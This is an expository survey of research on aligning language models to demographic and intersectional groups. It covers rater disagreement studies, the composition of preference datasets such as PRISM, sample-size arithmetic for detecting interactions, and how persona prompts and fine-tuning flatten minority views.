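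Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences between single groups were modest. A Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher personal harm score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% probability of giving a higher score than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. Between the youngest and oldest raters, the probability was 50.3%. All these gaps narrowed or stayed tiny when people guessed how harmful others would find the image.

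Rastogi and colleagues then measured each group's cohesion by dividing agreement within the group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A value above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12 and Gen Z raters (aged 18 to 27) scored 1.04, but Black Gen Z raters scored 1.38. Black millennials scored 1.29, and Black raters aged 44 and over scored 1.06. No combination of age and gender was significantly cohesive.

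The researchers conclude that people in smaller intersections agree with each other more than people in broad groups do. But of the 31 pairings they tested, only the results for Black Gen Z raters and Black millennials remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The tests cover only combinations of two attributes, although the paper's introduction claims higher cohesion for combinations of three.

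High cohesion in an intersectional group does not establish an interaction, because members can also agree strongly when they share several separate shifts that each pull their ratings the same way. Rastogi and colleagues did not compare the intersectional groups with an additive prediction. A crude version of that check adds the amounts by which the two single groups exceed 1, which predicts 1.16 for Black Gen Z raters, well below the observed 1.38. This hints that young Black raters share something that neither label predicts, but a measure of agreement needn't be additive even when people's average ratings are.

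The results on content agree with those from DICES. In simulations with panels of five raters, South Asian, Latine and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images, out of 450 bias images, that panels of everyone else usually passed as safe. The choice of panel therefore made no reliable difference of this kind on about 95% of the bias images, even though the researchers had selected the images for disagreement.

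### Which AI model people prefer

Harm ratings are only indirect evidence of what people want from an assistant. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measured this more directly by asking 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to chat with two anonymous models side by side and pick the better one or declare a tie. The study compared 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

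To check whether these attributes interact, Petrova and colleagues looked at how often each cell declared a tie. They predicted each cell's tie rate by adding each attribute's separate effect, then calculated how much of the variation between cells this left unexplained.

| Attributes combined | US: share due to interaction | US: largest gap | UK: share due to interaction | UK: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
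| Age and politics | 7.0% | 0.9 points | 35.2% | 3.6 points |
| Age and ethnicity | 41.3% | 2.0 points | 28.9% | 2.3 points |
| Politics and ethnicity | 40.7% | 1.9 points | 49.7% | 8.5 points |

Petrova and colleagues call the larger shares substantial and think that politics and ethnicity together create "unique preference patterns". That seems too strong. The 41% is a share of a very small amount of variation, and the average gap in the American tables was between 0.4 and 1 point. About a tenth of comparisons end in a tie, and a typical cell has about 500 comparisons, so chance alone would move a cell's tie rate by about 1.3 points. Much of the supposed interaction could therefore be noise.

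The 8.5-point gap in Britain is harder to dismiss as too small. But one cell in that table has only 26 observations, from Black supporters of the party Reform UK, and chance error in a cell that small is about 6 points. Tie rates also measure how decisive people are, not which model they like, so two cells could have identical tie rates and opposite favourites.

### How little demographics explain

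Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) describe *Who and What?* as the largest analysis of this kind. They reanalysed four datasets in which over 8,000 people gave more than 205,000 ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive text. Their models included up to 5,264 possible effects, among them every combination of two rater characteristics, and pushed small or uncertain effects towards zero. An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

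Hardly any demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. None did in the POPQUORN dataset, although *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had reported clear effects in the same data. It estimated, for example, that Hispanic raters scored comments 0.4 points lower on offensiveness than the reference group, with a p-value below 0.001. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how they modeled individual raters. POPQUORN has 13,036 ratings but only 262 raters. If a few people in a small group happen to be lenient, a model that treats each person's roughly 50 ratings as independent will attribute their personal habits to the group. Allowing each rater a personal baseline removes much of that false confidence.

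An interaction did survive in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. Among conservatives, older people gave lower ratings than younger people, but among liberals they gave higher ratings. Neither age nor ideology survived separately, so an analyst who checked one attribute at a time would have missed the pattern. This is a real case of the cancellation described earlier, and the best example in these studies of an intersection that its separate groups would not predict.

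To test how well such findings replicate, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 raters in another dataset, D3CODE, into two halves with similar demographics. Both halves had rated the same comments under the same instructions, but only about half the surviving effects appeared in both. A developer has little reason to build an effect into a model if it fails to carry over to a near-identical group of raters.

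Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about single traits. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of eight datasets by Deng and colleagues, in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from their group's average. It used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, with data on their gender, age, education and sexual orientation. Maurer and colleagues count it among the studies that found no convincing evidence that such information helps a model predict people's ratings.

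Weak demographic effects are a problem for group-level alignment in general, and adding more labels doesn't necessarily help. If two Catholic women differ from each other nearly as much as either differs from a secular man, a model conditioned on "Catholic woman" will be wrong about most Catholic women, and one conditioned on "queer Catholic woman" may not be much better.

### What public-health research finds

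Public-health researchers separate additive effects from interactions with a standard method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). They assign each person to a stratum, their word for a cell. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* gives the example of strata defined by sex, ethnicity, age and deprivation. The first model measures how much of the total variation between people lies between strata. The second adds the separate effect of each attribute. Any variation that remains between strata is interaction.

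In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, the variance between strata fell from 2.55 to 0.35 once the model included the separate effects, so additive effects accounted for 86% of that variance and interactions for 14%. Interactions made up 1.9% of all the variation in body mass index between individuals, and few strata had a significant interaction.

Intersectional strata usually account for a small part of the variation between people. Among about 10,600 university students in Germany, *Mental Health and the Intersection of Perceived Discrimination and Social Inequalities* reports that 7.0% of the variation in depressive symptoms, 8.3% in cognitive stress and 6.1% in exhaustion was between strata. The rest was between students in the same stratum. Dividing people more finely may not change this. *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity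 and discriminatory accuracy* (Humbert, 2024) found no significant relationship between the number of strata and the share of variation between them, using a survey of over 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations.

Even if only 7% of the variation lies between strata, a typical stratum's average is about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall average. That difference can matter a great deal to a health service planning for thousands of people, but it matters less to an assistant answering one person.

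*Understanding unequal ageing* also describes a dispute over what MAIHDA results reveal about intersectional disadvantage, in which Lizotte and colleagues raise concerns and Evans and colleagues reply that these are unfounded. The health studies measure body weight and depression, which are not preferences. They are useful here mainly because they show what a direct test would look like, and because the additive part was so dominant in the Spanish data.

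### Queer religious people

None of these studies surveyed queer religious people about what they want from advice, so the example used throughout this discussion lacks direct evidence. DIVE did not sample raters by religion or sexuality. The DICES raters could report their sexual orientation, but Homan and colleagues left it out of their models.

Measuring Hate Speech is more useful because it records both sexuality and religion. Maurer and colleagues therefore included the interaction between the two in their model of the dataset, but the interaction was not retained. This is weak evidence against the premise, because the cleaned dataset had 1,385 raters, of whom queer members of any one religion were presumably a small fraction, and the method shrinks uncertain effects towards zero. The cleaning also removed anyone who had reported more than one sexuality or more than one religion, which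 may have excluded some of the people whose identities are hardest to describe with one label.

The outcome these datasets measure is a bigger problem than their sample. Raters placed each text or image on a scale from harmless to harmful, which can show only whether a group is more or less sensitive. In the wedding example, queer religious women want a different reply than either larger group does, and harm ratings would not reveal that preference even if all of them held it.

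### Which questions produce interactions

On broad questions, people's separate identities seem to predict what they want at intersections fairly well. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the effects of separate identities were close to additive in American opinion polls. Petrova and colleagues measured interactions between identities when people choose between chatbots, and most were too small to distinguish from chance. For questions like these, a developer who adds up the shifts for separate groups will probably do about as well as one who models every combination.

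*Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that raters' attributes seem to affect ratings most when the content concerns their own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic text. The reaction to the lynching tree fits this, as do Maurer and colleagues' findings that women may rate gendered slurs as more toxic. But these are interactions between one identity and the content, so a developer could capture them by surveying single groups about the right topics. Interactions between two identities, such as age and ideology or being young and Black, appear irregularly in harm ratings, and researchers have not yet shown that most of them hold in new samples.

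The case for intersections is most plausible for questions on which a person's groups make conflicting demands, such as how to take a girlfriend to a church wedding, because few people outside the intersection ever face them. This argument rests on people's circumstances, and none of these studies tested it. Researchers could test it inexpensively by offering the same few replies to queer and straight people, both religious and secular, and comparing their choices. If the interaction were anywhere near the 72 points in the invented example, 20 people in each of the four combinations would be enough to detect it.

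## How many people at intersections do preference datasets contain?

An experiment on what queer religious people want from an assistant would need people from every combination of religion and sexuality. Developers mostly work with existing preference datasets, so it matters how many people at intersections those datasets contain. The collectors usually publish a total for each attribute, which sets only loose limits on how many people have a given combination of attributes.

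PRISM is one of the most diverse of these datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. All of them filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 then talked to language models about topics of their choice and rated the responses. Kirk and colleagues compare PRISM with five well-known earlier datasets, four of which had demographic details for 115 people or fewer.

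### Counting the overlaps in PRISM

PRISM's participants include 718 women, 21 non-binary people, 122 Black people, 487 Christians and 31 Muslims. The next table shows how many people would be in each overlap if the attributes were unrelated, and the most there could be, which is the smaller of the two groups' totals.

| Overlap | Expected if unrelated | Most possible |
|---|---|---|
| Christian women | 233 | 487 |
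| Black women | 58 | 122 |
| Muslim women | 15 | 31 |
| Black Muslims | 2.5 | 31 |
| Black non-binary people | 1.7 | 21 |
| Non-binary Muslims | 0.4 | 21 |

If gender and ethnicity were unrelated, there would be about a one in six chance that PRISM had no Black non-binary participants. Real attributes are related, so the true counts will differ from estimates that assume they aren't, and anyone can look them up in the public data.

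The table omits queer religious women because Kirk and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation, and the survey codebook has no variable for it. They did ask about age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, command of English, country of birth and country of residence. Three of the five earlier collections recorded sexual orientation. In the largest of those three, which had 533 respondents, 5% were lesbian or gay and 9% were bisexual. The comparison of these collections has no row for religion, so it doesn't show whether a researcher could find queer religious people in them.

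PRISM almost certainly includes some queer religious women. Of its 1,500 participants, 590 named a religion, and about 282 of those would be women if religion and gender were unrelated. If 5% to 14% of those women were queer, PRISM would contain 14 to 40 queer religious women. Their ratings are in the data, but no label identifies them. A few may have mentioned their sexuality in the short descriptions participants wrote of their values, but a search of those descriptions would find only the women who chose to mention it.

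### The census samples

Kirk and colleagues wanted PRISM to include samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States. Prolific offers samples of at least 300 people matched on age, gender and ethnicity, but it matches each attribute separately, so it doesn't match combinations such as young Black women. The two samples grew to 386 and 341 people because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, and Prolific had replaced them by the time they returned.

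Kirk and colleagues then tried to match the census one combination of demographic traits at a time. By the census proportions, a sample of 300 should include 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. They had no participants who were Asian women aged 45 to 54. After the correction, 243 British and 230 American participants remained, and some groups' shares still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points. The parts of PRISM that match the census best also exclude everyone who withheld a demographic detail, and they contain no non-binary people because the census tables had no such category.

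Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that matching a sample more closely on the attributes they recorded makes it smaller, and therefore less representative on the attributes they did not record. They did not record sexual orientation.

PRISM's recruitment rules also worked against a large group of intersections, those involving immigrants, such as Nigerian women in Britain. To keep expatriates from distorting the national samples, PRISM restricted recruitment to people living in the country where they were born, though about 12% of participants turned out to have moved. All 19 of its Nigerian-born participants lived outside Nigeria, so the rule should have excluded them.

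### What a small group's answers can show

For a yes-or-no question, the standard error of a group's answer is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share who say yes and *n* is the number of people asked. A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times as large. If opinion splits evenly, the figures are:

| People asked | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points |
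| 30 | 9.1 points | ±17.9 points |
| 5 | 22.4 points | ±43.8 points |

A result of 50% from five people is compatible with almost any true share. Even if none of the five chooses a certain reply, the true share who want it could be as high as 45%, because about one in 20 random samples of five from a group in which 45% want the reply would include no one who wants it.

Even DIVE, with about 21 people per cell, would have a standard error of 11 points for one cell's answer to a yes-or-no question.

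For a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence, a developer needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384 people from the group in question. If 5% of a population is queer, 20% is Catholic and half are women, and the three are unrelated, then queer Catholic women are 0.5% of the population. A random sample would need about 77,000 people to include 384 of them. PRISM cost roughly £9.90 per participant, so a sample that size would cost about £760,000 at the same rate. Developers can reduce this cost by oversampling, which means deliberately recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population. Paying only 384 queer Catholic women would cost about £3,800, if the developer could find them.

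The number of people who can be compared in PRISM is smaller still, because participants chose their own topics and rarely judged the same thing. Kirk and colleagues searched for cases where different people had asked essentially the same question. One cluster, around "Does God exist?", had seven religious and seven non-religious participants. That is enough to see that people disagree even when the question is the same, but a developer who wanted to know what religious women thought of the answers would have three or four people to ask.

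Choosing among 21 models is harder than estimating one percentage. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the models by the participants' ratings. The rankings varied so much by chance that the collective preference was split fairly evenly among the top ten models. Very few intersections in PRISM have 100 members.

### Who gains when one group chooses the model

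Kirk and colleagues also simulated having a panel of raters choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a panel, had it pick the model with the highest average rating, and measured how well that model suited a wider population. The two measures were the average rating people gave the model and how often they preferred it to the other models they saw. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a census-matched sample. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 and over.

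Smaller random panels were more likely to pick a worse model. In the American sample, all-male panels also did worse for the population than random panels of 100. All-White panels appeared to do better for the population as a whole than random panels of the same size, at every level of the outcome, but non-White people were worse off when an all-White panel chose.

This is probably because White people were the majority of the population whose welfare the simulation measured. The majority dominates the overall average, and a panel of 100 White people gives a less noisy estimate of the majority's favourite than a mixed panel with fewer White people. Kirk and colleagues report that White people were over-represented in the American sample even after their correction, which would strengthen this effect. A developer who looked only at the average for the whole population would conclude that the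 all-White panel was better.

The simulation compares groups defined by one attribute, so it can't show whether non-White women, for example, lost more than non-White men. Its "non-White" group also combines Black, Asian, Hispanic and other participants. No choice of panel would have satisfied everyone, since even the model that Americans chose most often came first only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

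### Larger datasets

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. It did not match the samples on religion or sexuality.

If queer Catholic women were 0.5% of these samples, the survey would include about 75 of them, for a standard error of 5.8 points. But each participant saw a random 20 of the 60 prompts, so only about 25 of the 75 would have answered each question. If they were spread evenly over five countries, there would be about five women per country. Italian and Indian Catholics may want different things, and estimating each country separately brings the standard error back to 22 points. The 0.5% is also too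 high for India, where Catholics are a small minority.

Zhang and colleagues then released Community Alignment, a preference dataset with 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. They balanced the annotators on age, gender and ethnicity. The number of comparisons is a poor measure of how many kinds of people took part, because one person can make many comparisons. A better measure is how many people judged the same responses. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, which is useful for studying disagreement. With ten annotators, though, the chance that at least one belongs to a group that makes up 0.5% of the pool is about 5%.

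Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that recruiting more participants would not solve. People can choose only from the responses they are shown, and language models tend to produce similar ones. The survey used everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations and help with writing. For most prompts, Zhang and colleagues selected responses to differ along two broad dimensions of values, one of which runs from traditional and religious to secular. Participants' choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards the secular end of that dimension and the individualistic end of the other. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values.

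In the wedding example, a queer Catholic woman can show that she wants reply B, which takes both her faith and her relationship seriously, only if it is among the replies she is offered. If all four candidates are versions of C, which treats her religion as the problem, her choice shows only which version she dislikes least. Adding a thousand women like her to the dataset would not fill this gap if they were offered the same kind of replies.

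Zhang and colleagues tested PRISM, which they call the most diverse open-source preference dataset, for this problem. Four standard steering and training methods all struggled to learn people's values from it, even along those two broad dimensions. To fix this, the researchers asked a single model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets that included a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and all four methods then learned much better. However, the researchers measured coverage only along the broad dimensions, so a set with one devout response and one secular response would count as diverse even if none of its responses suited a woman who is both devout and queer.

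### Public consultations by AI developers

Developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and proposed changes to the Spec.

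A group that makes up 0.5% of the participants would have five members. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants widely shared, so those five people could affect the outcome only if many others agreed with them. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023), an earlier exercise in which members of the public helped write principles for a model, involved about 1,000 Americans, so a group of the same proportion would also have had about five members.

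OpenAI acknowledges most of this. It says that the pool is small relative to the world's population, that requiring people to read English skewed the selection, and that no single default will satisfy everyone. The language requirement probably excluded more intersections than a reader would guess from the total number of participants. In a country where English is mainly the language of the educated, it excludes most poor people, and so most of the intersections that include poverty.

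*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset from the same participants that allows a closer look at what happens to minority views. For each prompt, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. The full version has 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each, and each criterion was rated by about 17 people on average. At 0.5% of the pool, a queer Catholic woman would be among the raters for about one prompt in 12.

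The full version gives someone in that position a fair amount of influence. To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If the average ratings are equal, a criterion that 16 people rated therefore gets only twice the weight of one that a single person wrote and rated. Adding up the ratings instead would have given it 16 times the weight.

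The "core" version is more selective, keeping at most four criteria per prompt, chosen because they have high average ratings and don't conflict with one another. Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. One example is a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. In the full version, participants wanted an answer to point out the drawbacks for women and include the Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice. The core version keeps a criterion about gender equality but drops the Islamic context. The example doesn't show who wrote either criterion, but a Muslim woman who wanted an answer to cover both would find only one of them in the core version.

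### The cost of detecting an interaction

An interaction has about twice the standard error of a single difference between groups, as in the earlier example with 1,000 people. Its variance is therefore about four times as large, so estimating it with the same precision takes about four times as many people.

Suppose *n* people divide evenly among four combinations of religious or secular and queer or straight, and the variance of one person's answer is σ² (0.25 for a yes-or-no question that splits evenly). The main effect of religion is the difference between two halves of the sample. The variance of an average is σ² divided by the number of people in it, and the variances add when one average is subtracted from another:

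variance of the main effect = σ²/(*n*/2) + σ²/(*n*/2) = 4σ²/*n*

The interaction compares the gap between religious and secular people among queer people with the same gap among straight people, so it involves all four averages, each from a quarter of the sample:

variance of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(*n*/4) = 16σ²/*n*

The interaction estimate has four times the variance of the main effect estimate, so matching the main effect's standard error takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, the standard error has to halve again, which takes another four times as many people, or 16 times in all.

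For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. On a yes-or-no question, that gives these sample sizes:

| Effect | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10-point main effect | 780 |
| 10-point interaction | 3,100 |
| 5-point interaction | 12,500 |

If half of PRISM's 1,500 people were in each group, they would comfortably be enough to detect the main effect but too few to detect either interaction. Kirk and colleagues say they had too little data to test so many sparse combinations.

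These figures assume four groups of equal size, but the groups in a random sample would be very unequal. If 5% of women are queer, 20% are Catholic, and the two are unrelated, only 1% of a random sample of women would be both. The variance of the estimated interaction is the sum of the variances of the four group averages, and most of it comes from the smallest group. Detecting a 10-point interaction would then take about 26,000 women instead of 3,100.

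For most intersections, the lack of a significant interaction in an existing dataset is weak evidence that none exists. The same arithmetic also doesn't support claims that a particular intersection does differ. A developer with no data on an intersectional group can't tell whether its separate demographic labels describe it well.

### Groups too small to report

Analysts often set a minimum number of people below which they won't report a group's results. This keeps readers from mistaking noise for a real difference, and it protects privacy. PRISM has one participant from Iceland, where Prolific had only 11 eligible workers, so publishing that person's gender, religion and age together would come close to identifying them. In some countries, Kirk and colleagues had so few available participants that they gave up balancing the sample by gender.

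If an analyst of PRISM set the minimum group size at 30, the dataset's 31 Muslims would qualify, but its non-binary people would not. If ethnicity and gender were unrelated, there would be about 58 Black women, enough to qualify. Adding age would leave about 12 Black women aged 18 to 24, too few to qualify. The minimum therefore excludes intersections much more readily than single groups.

The harm depends on what the analyst then does with the small group's answers. Deleting them also removes the group's members from the totals, while keeping them in the larger groups lets them count but dilutes them, as described earlier.

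### "Other" categories

Researchers who don't drop small groups usually merge them, which can lose a lot of detail. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and received 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. They sorted these into nine ethnic and twelve religious categories, then into seven and six for broader analysis (both counts include "Prefer not to say").

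In the broadest version of the categories, "Other" religion contains 30 people: 12 Buddhists, 6 followers of folk religions, 5 Hindus, and 7 Sikhs and others. "Other" ethnicity contains 39 people and combines Indigenous participants with Middle Eastern and Arab ones. Kirk and colleagues say that such categories have "limited or flawed real-world meaning". An average for "women of other religions" would combine women of different religions, and the preferences of Hindu and Buddhist women could cancel out.

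Familiar categories also merge different people. The queer Catholic woman would be a "Christian" in PRISM, along with Baptists and Pentecostals. Kirk and colleagues generally assigned people to a religion if they identified with it culturally, even if they did not believe in it. So a devout Catholic and an atheist who still thinks of herself as Catholic could have the same label, though they might want very different advice about a church wedding. PRISM's regions have the same problem, since 94% of the participants from its "Middle East" region were from Israel.

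Kirk and colleagues kept the original descriptions in the published data, so other researchers can undo the merging, although the groups will then be very small again. Researchers can't do this with a dataset that records only that someone ticked "Other".

### People who conceal their sexuality

Adding a question about sexual orientation would help, but some people would not answer it truthfully. People who could lose their family, job or liberty if their sexuality became known have good reason to conceal it from a survey company. OpenAI's participants, for example, included people in Kenya, where sex between men was a crime at the time. The PRISM consent form stated that the researchers would publish the data without names, but that details such as gender, nationality and religion could identify participants. Including that warning was the honest way to ask for consent, but it also gave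 participants a good reason not to disclose anything they wanted to keep secret.

A small group looks even smaller in survey data when some of its members conceal their identity. If only 40% of queer religious women disclose their sexuality, a researcher needs two and a half times as many respondents to identify the same number as if all of them did. Most surveys, including PRISM, offer a "Prefer not to say" option so people don't have to lie. But analysts often exclude those who choose it, as Kirk and colleagues did when they matched their samples to the census.

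A more serious problem is that the women who disclose may want different things from those who don't. Suppose a sample includes 1,000 queer religious women, of whom 400 disclose their sexuality. Of those 400, 80% want help taking a girlfriend to the wedding. Only 30% of the other 600 want that, because turning up with a girlfriend would reveal their sexuality. Half of the 1,000 women want this kind of help, but the survey would count the 600 as straight and put the figure at 80%.

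Concealment also distorts the data on queer people in general. If religious people are more likely than secular people to hide their sexuality, those who appear as queer in a dataset will be disproportionately secular. A developer who uses that dataset to estimate what being queer adds to a religious woman's preferences will be relying largely on people who never had to reconcile their sexuality with a religion. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate for people willing to disclose their sexuality, but it wouldn't correct this bias.

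## Whose views does a model give when it is told only a nationality or a religion?

Preference datasets contain so few people at the intersections of demographic groups that a developer who wants to serve a particular community usually relies on a broad label, such as a country or a religion. The easiest way to apply one is a persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a Nigerian or a Catholic. A user who mentions her religion supplies a label in much the same way. A language model continues text, so the label raises the probability of text that tended to follow such labels in its training data. This process doesn't involve asking Nigerians for their views, and outsiders may have written much of the text about them.

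Developers can fine-tune a model on replies from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values. Each training example describes a respondent, asks the question and gives the option that person chose. Training raises the model's probability of choosing that option. If 60% of Nigerian respondents agreed with a statement and 40% disagreed, the model that fits those examples best gives "agree" a probability of 60%.

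The views of the 40% can therefore survive training, but they disappear if an evaluator always takes the model's most probable answer, which is "agree". Some common scores also favour models that never give the minority's answer. If the evaluator counts how often the model's answer matches each respondent's, a model that agrees 60% of the time will match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always agrees will match 60% of the time.

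### Nations and cultures

Surveys usually report results by country, so the country is a convenient label for a culture. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 benchmarks of how models handle culture. The faults they list include treating nation states as cultures, treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture, and overlooking diversity within a culture. They point out that anthropologists study culture as something people act out and argue over, which a country's average answer can't capture.

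Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, measured some of this diversity. They recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re3Culture, selecting them by language, length of residence, family background and self-described identity as well as nationality. On a standard questionnaire about personal values, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The demographic groups are smaller, so their averages are noisier, which probably inflates the within-culture figure. But samples restricted to one demographic group also differed from the full sample more than random subsets did, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

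Social scientists disagree about how much nations matter. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, contrast Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, with Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend nations as strong cultural units. Their own results give some support to both. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, then measured how closely 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel agreed with each model. For one question, the score is

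agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

and a person's overall score is the average over all the questions.

A person's country alone accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income, age and religion. When the researchers reweighted the national samples to have similar social make-ups, the gaps between countries barely shrank. Nationality therefore provides information that a list of demographic traits does not. But country and all 15 characteristics together accounted for at most 43% of the variation.

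The usefulness of a country label also depends on the question. On 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less of the variation for six of the ten models. Wightman and her co-authors suggest that broader questions, such as those about climate change or the European Union, may reflect a country's political climate and media. Advice about a family wedding probably depends more on personal values, so a user's nationality may be a weak guide to the reply she wants.

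### Fine-tuning and the majority answer

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested how country-level fine-tuning affects minority answers. They trained six small open models on answers from 20 World Values Survey respondents in each of 14 countries. They then asked the models 31 survey questions and compared the answers with those of 80 respondents per country. The prompts gave the country and details such as age, sex and education. Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment score, which gives partial credit for near misses, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

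The next table shows how variety changed. Its ranges cover all six models, and the fine-tuned figures include a second version of each model, trained without the American and Australian answers.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers for different countries (0 = identical) | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| How often the answer was the most common human one | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |
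| Distinct answers per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

Even before fine-tuning, the models' answers varied less than people's. After fine-tuning, they answered a given question the same way for most personas. A model that had learned each country's majority view would still answer differently for Nigerians and New Zealanders wherever the two majorities differed. One version of Google's Gemma 2 scored only 0.5 on the first measure, meaning the country in the prompt made almost no difference to its answers.

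One question asked how often people attend religious services. The fine-tuned models mostly gave the most common answer, which 39% of respondents chose. A model that always gives that answer is wrong about the other 61%. On a question about trusting people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "do not trust very much". Zhang, Xu and Zhang interpret this as the models choosing a cautious middle option close to most people's answers. That can't be the full explanation, because "trust somewhat" would have earned a higher score. More than half of the respondents chose it, so no other option is closer to people's answers on average.

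The researchers always took each model's most probable answer, which exaggerates how much the models differ from people. Two countries can share a most common answer while their citizens disagree among themselves, and this procedure hides that disagreement. The procedure can't explain why answers varied less after fine-tuning, since the researchers used it both before and after. But the fine-tuned models may still have given reasonable probabilities to other answers, which a developer could check by sampling repeatedly.

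They also looked at the group of Nigerians whom the models fitted worst, which they describe only as having particular socio-economic attributes. They write that fine-tuning severely disrupted alignment with this group in all the model families, but their figures are more mixed. After fine-tuning on all 14 countries, alignment with the group rose in three models, barely changed in one and fell in two, by 16% and 27%. It fell in all six models only when they were trained without American and Australian data.

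Prompts that name a country can have a similar effect without any fine-tuning. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) asked ten models to answer World Values Survey questions for ten countries, using six wordings of the prompt. On religious values, the models' shared answer matched the human consensus on every question in the five more ethnically diverse countries, and on 80% of questions in the other five. But the models agreed with one another more than the people did. A model could therefore describe a country's typical religious view correctly and still make dissent seem rarer than it is. The evidence is indirect, because the study compared single answers from different models and prompts and did not ask any model how much people in a country disagree.

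### Profiles and the people they describe

A label can also improve predictions for a group while misrepresenting its individual members. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. Each profile listed the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socio-economic status and immigration status. The models then answered 55 questions, and the researchers correlated each model's answers with the real person's.

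They also measured homogenization, using each demographic group's median answers as its centre. A model pulled a person towards the group if its answers for that person were closer to the centre than the person's own answers were. By chance, one group member's answers are closer to the centre than another's about 50% of the time.

| Model | Correlation, no profile | Correlation, with profile | Pulled towards group, with profile | Pulled towards group, with conversation |
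|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83% | 72% |

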